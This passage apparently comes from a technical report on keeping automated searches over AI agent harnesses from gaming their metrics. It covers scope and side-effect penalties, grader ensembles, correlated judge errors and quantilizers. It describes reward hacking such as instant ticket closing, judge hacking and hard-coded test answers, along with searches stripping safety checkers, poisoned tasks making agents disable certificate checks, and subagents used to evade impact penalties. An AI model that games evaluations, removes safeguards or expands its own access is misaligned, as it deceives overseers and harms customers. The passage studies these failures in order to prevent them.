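Unregularized search gained 3.4 points on the search set, 2.0 on the held-out legal tasks and 0.6 on the unseen benchmarks. Roughly half of the drop appeared on fresh tasks of the same kind, which is overfitting, and the other half appeared only when the kind of work changed. The harnesses that other methods produced suggest where the second half came from. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated the benchmark's grading scheme. Another search accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to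 marked-up versions of legal documents. RRSI accepted four of the 32 candidates it scored, and all four added checks that the agent runs on its own work just before finishing.

The gain on unseen benchmarks matters less to a company that wants a pipeline to handle only support tickets than to someone building a general agent. On tasks of the same kind, the charges would have given the company 0.3 more points, a much smaller token bill and a harness with four accepted edits to review.

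RRSI's harness still used 55 percent more tokens than the one it started from. *HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can also cut costs below the starting point. It treats cost as a second objective and discards any candidate that passes fewer validation tests than the original harness. On Terminal-Bench 2, its performance-focused version solved 80.8 percent of tasks at \$0.72 each, compared with 69.5 percent at \$0.89 for the original. The new version's hooks, pieces of code that run during a task, enforce a budget of tool calls suited to each task.

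The search in *MemoHarness* (2026) gives cost much less weight, ranking candidates by correctness and using cost only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when scores are averages over many graded tasks, so this hardly restrains growth. But the search starts from a minimal harness with no tools or memory, so even the parts a person would include by default have to prove useful.

### What tokens do not measure

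The customer memory might add 3 percent to the length of a prompt by including a few stored fields about each customer. If the candidate closes ten more tickets, a gain of 0.05, the cost rule would allow growth of 187 percent. Other changes in scope may even save tokens. A drafter with full access to the billing system doesn't need to ask the customer for an invoice number. Skipping a security check also rarely uses more tokens than making it. Shah and Kathrotia describe attacks in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks, such as verification of web certificates.

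A penalty on token use can also lead the tuner to remove safeguards. Suppose the company's checker uses 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens per ticket and doesn't affect the closure rate, because customers rarely notice a breach of company policy. A candidate without the checker uses 20 percent fewer tokens and scores the same. It clears RRSI's noise floor, and the saving makes its total positive under the rule for gains within the noise. RRSI lets a team add fixed checks for its own domain, and this company would need one.

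The novelty term $\nu$ works against boundedness because it rewards the first tool, skill, memory or subagent added to the harness. Xia and colleagues use it to keep the search exploring. In a support pipeline, it could help a persistent memory get adopted before it had shown any measurable benefit.

### Penalties on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on charges for scope well before anyone searched over harnesses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

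$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, and $d$ measures how much the two differ. The weight $\beta$ should be large enough that an agent crossing a room won't break a vase to save a second, but small enough that an agent making an omelette will still break eggs.

The choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers changes that the agent did not cause, and the agent gains by preventing them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. A support pipeline with this penalty might obstruct customers who want to cancel their own accounts. If the baseline is the world in which the agent had never acted, the agent can collect its reward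 and then undo its work. In their example, an agent rescues a vase from the belt, takes the reward, and puts the vase back to be smashed. A pipeline could likewise fix an account, count the ticket as closed and reverse the fix. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by following the consequences of both choices forward in time.

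Their measure of difference, relative reachability, is the average loss in the ability to reach other states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s', z_i) - R(s, z_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state after the action, $s'$ is the baseline, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the possible states. $R(x, y)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so its penalty is larger.

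Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. In the notation of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the penalty for an action $a$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, a_0) \,\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after the action, and $a_0$ is a baseline such as doing nothing. The agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, scaled to the situation. The absolute value makes gains in ability cost as much as losses. Relative reachability charges only for losses, so it would miss a pipeline that acquires new powers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents in small grid worlds act conservatively,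 which suggests that a designer need not list every harm in advance.

### Charging a pipeline for scope

A support pipeline has no convenient list of reachable states, but a team can count the resources each version can access. The sensible baseline for the scope charge is the first version that people approved, because measuring against the most recently accepted version would let scope grow a little in every round.

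| Charge on | What to count | Example in the support pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tools, files and services beyond those of the approved version | A tool that issues credits |
| Side effects | Changes outside the ticket, weighted by how hard they are to undo | Closing a customer's account |
| Persistent memory | Fields that outlast a ticket and that a later ticket can read | How often a customer reopens tickets |
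| Contact with outsiders | Messages to anyone other than the person who opened the ticket | An email to the customer's manager |

Suppose the company subtracts one point of closure rate for each stored field and four points for each new tool that spends money. The customer memory has three fields and a credit tool, so its penalty is seven points. Its gain of five points is now less than the penalty, and the search drops it. The search would have kept it if the gain had been eight points.

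Evidence from agents supports penalizing every spare permission. *OverAct* (2026) gave tool-using agents more permitted tools than a task needed. The agents used the surplus roughly in proportion to its size, while task completion hardly changed. Permitting only the necessary tools cut the excess use without lowering completion, but someone must know the smallest sufficient set beforehand. A search that penalizes each permission could help find that set.

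Penalties on harm have had mixed results. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another, some of which could damage the work of a team that was not present. A penalty cut harm among those favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of all favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents keep cooperating in safer ways. *RLVP* (2026) rewards the outcome and penalizes forbidden steps, such as repeating a request just after a refusal. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell to almost zero and success stayed high. On another benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model tested there rarely succeeded with or without it. *RLVP* trains a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about searches over harnesses.

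In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a controller decides at each step which tools an agent can see, with a penalty $\lambda$ for showing dangerous ones. Agents completed 89 percent of harmless tasks when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less and all of them when it was at least 1. There was no unauthorized access to dangerous tools at any setting. The protection therefore came from a fixed rule, and the penalty affected only how many harmless tasks the agents completed.

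This is a good argument for keeping the most dangerous items out of the trade-off. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) applies a related idea to harness search. It measures security risk and usefulness separately and looks for the lowest-risk harness among those that remain useful enough. The support company might do the reverse and maximize solved tickets within a fixed limit on scope. Then no increase in solved tickets, however large, would permit contacting a customer's manager.

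Whichever form the limit takes, it has to apply during the search. *Harmony Harness* tuned one harness using only its search-set score. On held-out tasks, the tuned harness scored 35.0 on a combined measure of function and safety, compared with 43.3 for the untuned harness. The agent received only functional feedback, which did not reward adding the missing security checks.

The search should also have no influence over its own limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that if an agent's permissions follow the needs it claims, its changing memory and instructions help to justify expanding them. It proposes a fixed ceiling on permissions, consistent with Shah and Kathrotia's rule that no version may have wider access than its parent.

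### Costs that move out of sight

Charging for some resources pushes the search toward using more of those the team doesn't count. Pan and colleagues left running time out of their objective because it varies with server load. On ProgramBench, their cheapest harness for GPT-5.5 cut the cost per task from \$2.65 to \$2.18, but the average time rose from 669 to 985 seconds. RRSI counts only the tokens of the agent's own model, so a tool that passes the work to an outside service could avoid the charge. The support pipeline could save tokens by making customers run the diagnosis themselves.

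Splitting an edit also allows more token growth, because each adoption receives the base allowance $\beta_0$ again. Under the office-work settings, one edit that gains 1.2 points may add up to 52 percent to the tokens, while two edits that gain 0.6 points each may add up to 31 percent each, which compounds to 72 percent. Measuring growth from the original harness would prevent this.

Scope can escape the penalty in the same way. Stuart Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows that an agent can avoid many impact penalties by building a second agent, because the penalties cover only what the first agent can do. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes a case closer to pipelines, where an agent updates two parts of its stored state and the combination opens access that neither update opens alone. A team that penalizes each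 edit separately would assign no penalty for that access. The scope count has to cover the assembled pipeline, including every service it calls, and should come from logs the pipeline can't edit. It will still miss effects that leave no log entry, such as a customer giving up.

### Who sets the weights

Xia and colleagues calibrated $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that the rule would accept the largest real improvement from the opening rounds and reject a marginal one. They judged those candidates on the search set, so an early winner that relied on a shortcut would have loosened the rule for the rest of the run. They did not sweep the settings or consult the unseen benchmarks, which limits this risk, and the results on those benchmarks suggest the values were reasonable.

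A deeper problem is that the rule allows more growth for larger gains in the proxy score, and the least trustworthy gains are often the largest. The invoice rule from the billing outage gained 15 points on the 200 tickets. Under the office-work settings, a candidate with that gain may use more than six times as many tokens as the incumbent.

The company could instead base the charge on real prices, set outside the search. Suppose a solved ticket saves \$4 of staff time and tokens cost \$2 per million. The candidate that wrote three replies would cost an extra 2.4 cents per ticket and save 10 cents, if the extra tickets it closed were really solved. The company should then adopt it, although the cost rule rejected it. RRSI's charge is stricter than the actual token cost because it is meant to restrain complexity, and a team that replaces it with real prices may lose that restraint when tokens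 are cheap.

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight from observed harm. Their system applies a penalty to each action an agent takes, and after every action it updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ the tolerated rate and $\eta$ the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. They prove that the long-run rate of harm stays near the target, provided that a large enough weight makes the agent fall back on a safe baseline. But the update needs someone to notice the harm. If nobody records that the pipeline sends closing notes at night to tired customers, the weight keeps falling.

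Fresh data partly solves the problem of weights tuned on the search set. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) derives an acceptance rule that uses new, independent validation tasks, and a team could choose its weights on such tasks too. A team that changes the weights during the search must also recalculate the scores of earlier versions. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when permission rules tighten during a search, archived scores go out of date and can keep unsafe versions in circulation until someone retests them.

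## Using several independent graders

REUSE and RRSI's cost rule both treat the score as accurate, so an exploit such as closing tickets instantly can satisfy both. One remedy is to use several graders that work differently. Instant closing passes a grader that counts closed tickets, but it should fail one that reads the conversation and another that checks whether the customer's account works again. Solving the customer's problem passes all three, so a pipeline that scores well on all of them is probably solving the problem.

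### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose $J$ graders give a candidate the scores $s_1, \dots, s_J$ on a common scale. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to merge such scores into one number:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_j, \qquad s_{\min} = \min_j s_j, \qquad s_{\text{pen}} = \bar{s} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

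Three ways to merge the graders' scores are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance among the graders, weighted by $\lambda$. A unanimous veto keeps the scores separate. Each grader has a pass mark, and the search drops any candidate that misses one and ranks the rest by some other score.

Suppose the support-ticket company scores three candidates by closure rate, a model judge's rating of the replies, and staff ratings of a sample of them. It sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 and every pass mark to 55.

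| Candidate | Closure rate | Model judge | Staff | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better troubleshooting | 62 | 66 | 64 | 64.0 | 62 | 64.0 | Passes |
| Instant closing | 99 | 70 | 35 | 68.0 | 35 | 61.2 | Rejected |
| Confident tone that makes customers give up | 75 | 78 | 74 | 75.7 | 74 | 75.6 | Passes |

The mean works well when graders make small random errors, which tend to cancel. But it ranks instant closing above better troubleshooting, because one very high score outweighs the staff's objection. The minimum prevents this as long as one grader recognizes the exploit, but it also lets the harshest grader block a good candidate. The variance penalty helps against exploits that graders disagree about, but it also penalizes a candidate whose merits only one grader can see.

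A veto by any one grader suits requirements that no gain should offset, such as a ban on contacting outsiders. But if three graders each wrongly and independently reject 10 percent of good candidates, the veto rejects about 27 percent of them. None of the rules catches the confident tone, because all three graders overrate it.

### How often an exploit gets past every grader

Suppose each of three graders passes an exploit 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pass it with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Among 1,000 exploiting candidates, we expect one to pass all three graders, and the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. A single one may be enough for the search to select an exploit, because it keeps the highest scorer and exploits often score very well.

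Shared errors make this far worse. Let $u$ be the share of exploits that no grader can see, and let each grader independently miss a fraction $p$ of the others. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all } J \text{ graders pass}) = u + (1-u)\,p^J$$

With $u = 0.05$ and $p \approx 0.053$, each grader still passes 10 percent of exploits, but about 5 percent get past all three. About 50 of the 1,000 candidates get through instead of one, and ten graders would let through about as many. The correlation between two graders' errors is 0.47.

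A proposer that sees the scores doesn't choose exploits at random, because once it finds one that all the graders miss, it can keep refining it.

### What should differ between graders

Asking several models the same question protects against one model's quirks, but it doesn't help if the question measures the wrong thing. If a company's support pipeline closes tickets instantly without solving the problem, three models that check whether each ticket is closed will all correctly pass it. The company needs a different metric, such as whether the customer's problem recurs.

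Using different kinds of check protects against weaknesses that models share. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes prompt-optimization loops in production that gamed a model judge by copying its phrasing and obtaining the correct labels from their environment. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules in code, contained both exploits. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows that exploits can be simpler. When models were trained against judges of grade-school maths answers, the judges were easy to exploit with ordinary wrong solutions.

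Code can pass a fixed check, such as a unit test, by storing the expected answer. A model judge can look for this kind of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such cheating on programming problems, reports that GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and caught every known cheat. It adds that other researchers had less success with model judges, including on software repairs in larger code bases.

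Staff can notice harms that nobody wrote a check for, but they can read only a few tickets. If an exploit affects 5 percent of tickets, a random sample of 20 includes none of them 36 percent of the time.

For the support pipeline, this suggests combining a simulator that replays customers, a database check that the promised fix took effect, a model judge that reads the whole conversation, and spot checks by staff. These graders fail in different ways, but none is fully independent. If the same model plays the customers and judges the conversations, it may accept the same unhelpful reply in both roles.

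### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested the combination rules most thoroughly on reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers train language models to get higher scores from a reward model, and metric exploitation in this setting is called over-optimization.

Coste and colleagues needed a known measure of true quality, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed.

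One of their tests, best-of-$n$ selection, resembles a round of the outer loop because a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the graders pick the winner. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

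Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small extra penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced quality. These results probably overstate the benefit of ensembles somewhat, because an exploit that also fooled the 7-billion-parameter model would have counted as an improvement.

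Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the graders need to be. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained each one five times on human preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

An ensemble of separately pretrained reward models picked summaries of Reddit posts that a larger reward model rated above the baseline 90.0 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for the average single reward model. Separate pretraining helped even though the runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of training text.

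But the members of the ensembles still shared errors. On an assistant task, about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data used a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another, where the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

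The rule for combining the graders' scores mattered less. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead prefers the minimum, as simpler and better suited to uncertainty from limited training data. Neither paper treats the rule as a substitute for graders that make different errors.

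### Judges that make the same mistakes

Harness searches are more likely to use prompted language models as judges than to train reward models. A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of effective votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\bar{\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to 2.5 effective votes.

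*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 items, and used the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Its main panel of ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table also includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check automatically generated labels for e-commerce.

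| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote against its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0 percent; best judge 71.8 |
| Kohli, preferred responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7 percent; best judge 95.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 percent; average judge 66 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 percent; average judge 92 |
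| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 percent; average judge 78 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 | Better than every judge |

On Kohli's sentence pairs, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Some of these errors may reflect real ambiguity, but even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Better weighting of the judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap to an independent panel.

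Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family adds more than a new prompt, but less than an independent judge would. Human panels did better in Kohli's data, where ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

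The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is. The mixed panel of eleven had the most effective votes but was less accurate than the three frontier models alone. The number can also make judges look more independent when a subgroup of them fails together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges prone to position bias had favoured the weaker response. The panel's majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

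### Panels under search pressure

These measurements use ordinary test items, but a search looks for items the graders get wrong, so it will tend to find the errors they share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the damage when a generator produces $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Suppose each grader's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors of two graders have correlation $\rho$, and all are roughly normal. The expected overstatement of the winner's quality, apart from any constant bias, is then at most

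$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With $\sigma$ at 10 points and 60 candidates, the bound is 28.6 points for one grader and 16.5 for three independent graders. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound for three graders is 23.4 points, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 20.2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the graders' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If every grader scores confident-sounding replies 5 points too high, the scores look the same as if the graders were accurate and those replies were 5 points better. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

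In a test of the combination rules, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of problems, compared with 10.8 percent for the minimum score and 7.5 percent for the best single judge. No rule was clearly better than the mean. The panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points and overstated quality less. Only 3 percent of all the answers were correct, so the selection problem was unusually hard.

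Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that an error shared by graders can also teach a system to withhold correct answers. They trained language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", with judges' verdicts as the reward. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. One training set contained only 12 such capitals that the model already knew, and a single judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98 percent of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", most of the right answers came back.

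A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and training two models against it removed 85 and 95 percent of the category. The vote's strictness explains part of the loss, since random rejections that made the models abstain equally often removed 19 percent for one model and 50 percent for the other. Neither overall accuracy nor the abstention rate revealed the problem.

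This result comes from training model weights, so it is indirect evidence about harness search, but a proposer could produce the same effect with one line of a prompt. If every judge gives low scores to replies about refunds, the winning router may pass all refund requests to a person. The company would notice only if it broke its scores down by type of ticket.

### What any finite set of metrics leaves out

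Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that adding metrics can't remove the problem altogether. They assume that quality has $N$ dimensions, that the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited amount of effort. They also assume that effort on a dimension always helps, with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the qualities. The weights are

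$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \theta r_i + (1-\theta) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\theta) w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is how much people value a dimension, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the ideal allocation would, and that total quality falls short of the ideal.

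Suppose a pipeline has three units of effort to divide among closing tickets, giving accurate information and respecting customers' time. Each quality equals the square root of its effort, all the $w_i$ and $r_i$ are 1, and $\theta$ is 0.8. Total quality is highest, at 3, when each gets one unit. If the company measures only closure, total quality is 2.33, and respecting customers' time gets 0.11 units. If it also measures accuracy, total quality rises to 2.67, but respecting customers' time, which is still unmeasured, gets only 0.06 units.

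The theorem compares the agent with an ideal use of the same effort, not with the pipeline before tuning, so tuning may still be an improvement. It also doesn't imply a large loss. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones. The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the evaluation misses something, although that is hard to dispute for a support pipeline.

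A second result is that adding tools can reduce coverage. If a fixed share $\alpha$ of tool pairs interact, $T$ tools have at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions, while teams usually add a fixed number of checks per tool. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two checks per tool, four tools have seven dimensions and eight checks. Twenty tools have 115 dimensions and 40 checks, so coverage drops to 35 percent. The company can avoid this by keeping the pipeline's list of tools short. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

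Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. When the set of possible behaviours is rich enough, the only useful unhackable proxy ranks them exactly as the true reward does. When the set is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. A company choosing among 100 configurations therefore has a safe proxy in principle, but the theorem doesn't help it find one without knowing the true reward.

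### Keeping one grader out of the selection

A team can hold one grader back as an alarm. The search selects with the other graders, and after each promotion the reserved grader scores the new incumbent. Only the engineers see the result. If, for example, the selection score has risen by 15 points since the start and the reserved score by only 3, they stop the search and look for the cause. The reserved grader serves as the outside measure that Afrin and Shihab's proof calls for, as long as it doesn't share the other graders' errors.

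Eisenstein and colleagues give the closest evidence that this can work. They judged their trained models with a larger reward model that learned from the same preference data, and also with PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. PaLM 2 exposed more over-optimization. They also point to an earlier experiment that may have understated the problem, because the reward models it used for training and for measurement were built on models pretrained on the same data.

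A reserved model from another family may also be an unreliable reference. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models and found that the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an alarm could depend on which model the team had chosen. For a support pipeline, staff judgements or later account records are better references than another language model.

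The reserved grader's alarm becomes less reliable once the team uses it to select candidates. Suppose each exploit has a 10 percent chance of passing the reserved grader. If the team stops at the first alarm and investigates, it has a 10 percent chance of missing the exploit. If it instead discards each flagged candidate and resumes the search until one raises no alarm, the reserved grader becomes another veto. The chance that at least one exploit has passed is then 65 percent after ten independent exploits and 88 percent after 20.

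Fresh tickets prevent the search from fitting particular tickets, as it can with a reused test set, but they don't restore the lost independence. The reserved grader keeps its blind spots, and repeated selection favours candidates that exploit them. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for adaptive search has the same weakness, because it requires the graders' errors to stay centred and limited regardless of what the search has learned. Lonkar's gate uses its trusted evaluator in every adoption decision, so it needs a separate grader for the alarm.

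After an alarm, the team should fix the cause, for instance by removing the tool that issues credits or correcting the metric that rewarded them. It can then add the old reserved grader to the selection panel and reserve a new one.

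## Sampling from the good candidates instead of taking the best

In each round of the outer loop, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the incumbent, so one exploit that fools all the graders is enough to replace the current pipeline. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the "quantilizer", which instead picks at random among the top-scoring options in a distribution that people trust. If the distribution consists of actions a person might take, the result is a compromise between imitating the person and maximizing the score, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015).

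### The guarantee

In a harness search, the options are candidates. Let $P$ be the base distribution, so that $P(H)$ is the probability that the trusted source writes candidate $H$. Sort the candidates by score and keep the highest ones until their probabilities add up to $q$. The quantilizer then draws from what is left, which makes each surviving candidate $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$Q_q(H) = \begin{cases} P(H)/q & \text{if } H \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

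If several candidates tie at the boundary, they share the remaining probability in proportion to $P$. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this rule and extends theorems about power-seeking to quantilizers.

Now let $c(H) \ge 0$ be the harm that candidate $H$ would do, whether or not anyone can measure it. The expected harm of the quantilizer's pick is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_{H \text{ in top } q} \frac{P(H)}{q}\, c(H) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{H} P(H)\, c(H) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

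The inequality holds because the second sum adds only nonnegative terms. With $q = 0.1$, the pick does at most 10 times the harm of a random draw from the base, and with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times. According to MIRI, no other rule with the same limit on harm reaches a higher expected score.

The proof does not require knowing which candidates are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where the pick is very likely safe although nobody has inspected the apples. It also applies the bound to errors in the score. If the score overrates candidates from the base by at most 0.5 points on average, it overrates the pick of a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ by at most 5 points in expectation.

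Suppose one in 1,000 candidates in the support-ticket search is harmful, like the instant closing or the customer memory, and that harmful candidates outscore all others. If the team scores 1,000 candidates and takes the best, it adopts a harmful one whenever the batch contains one, which has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63 percent. With a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$, the probability of adopting a harmful candidate is at most $0.001/0.1$, or 1 percent.

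The team can't sort every candidate the proposer might write, but it can score $N$ of them and pick at random from the top $k$. Each of the $N$ is harmful with probability $p$, and the random pick lands on any given one with probability at most $1/k$, so

$$\Pr(\text{harmful pick}) \le \frac{N}{k}\,p$$

Best-of-10 is the case $N = 10$, $k = 1$, and it obeys the same 1 percent cap.

| How the team picks | Candidates scored | Cap on a harmful pick | Average percentile of the pick's score |
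|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, unscored | 0 | 0.1 percent | 50.0 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1 percent | 90.9 |
| At random from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 1 percent | 94.6 |
| At random from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 percent | 95.0 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | None (63 percent in the worst case) | 99.9 |

So a search that takes the best of a few candidates is already close to a quantilizer, and most of the danger comes from large batches and many rounds. The caps add up over rounds, so the chance of having adopted a harmful candidate can reach 20 percent after 20 rounds of best-of-10, if each round's proposals remain as safe as the first. A typical Meta-Harness run of 60 candidates would have a cap of 6 percent. Even if the company adopted a random, unscored proposal each round, the cap over 20 rounds would be 2 percent, so a tighter limit requires fewer rounds or a safer proposer.

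The guarantee covers harms but not unmeasured benefits, such as a reply that teaches a customer to avoid the problem. *When to use quantilization* notes that the standard theorems give the best lower bound on true performance when hidden effects can only be harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a related bound that also covers lost performance. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. The bound assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that good states are plentiful, with at most a share $\delta$ of states having a true reward below $\delta$.

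If a share $\varepsilon$ of states is corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the threshold is 0.968, and at least 3.2 percent of states reach it. Even if these include every corrupt state, at most 3.2 percent of the states the agent chooses from are corrupt. Its average true reward is then at least $0.968 \times 0.968$, or about 0.94 out of 1. Everitt and colleagues also built two agents that maximize expected reward, one of which tries to correct for the corruption. Under the same conditions, both can lose nearly all of the reward.

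This works because legitimate high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. But in a harness search, if real improvements are hard to find and exploits are easy to find, the top tenth may consist mostly of exploits.

### Other ways to choose less sharply

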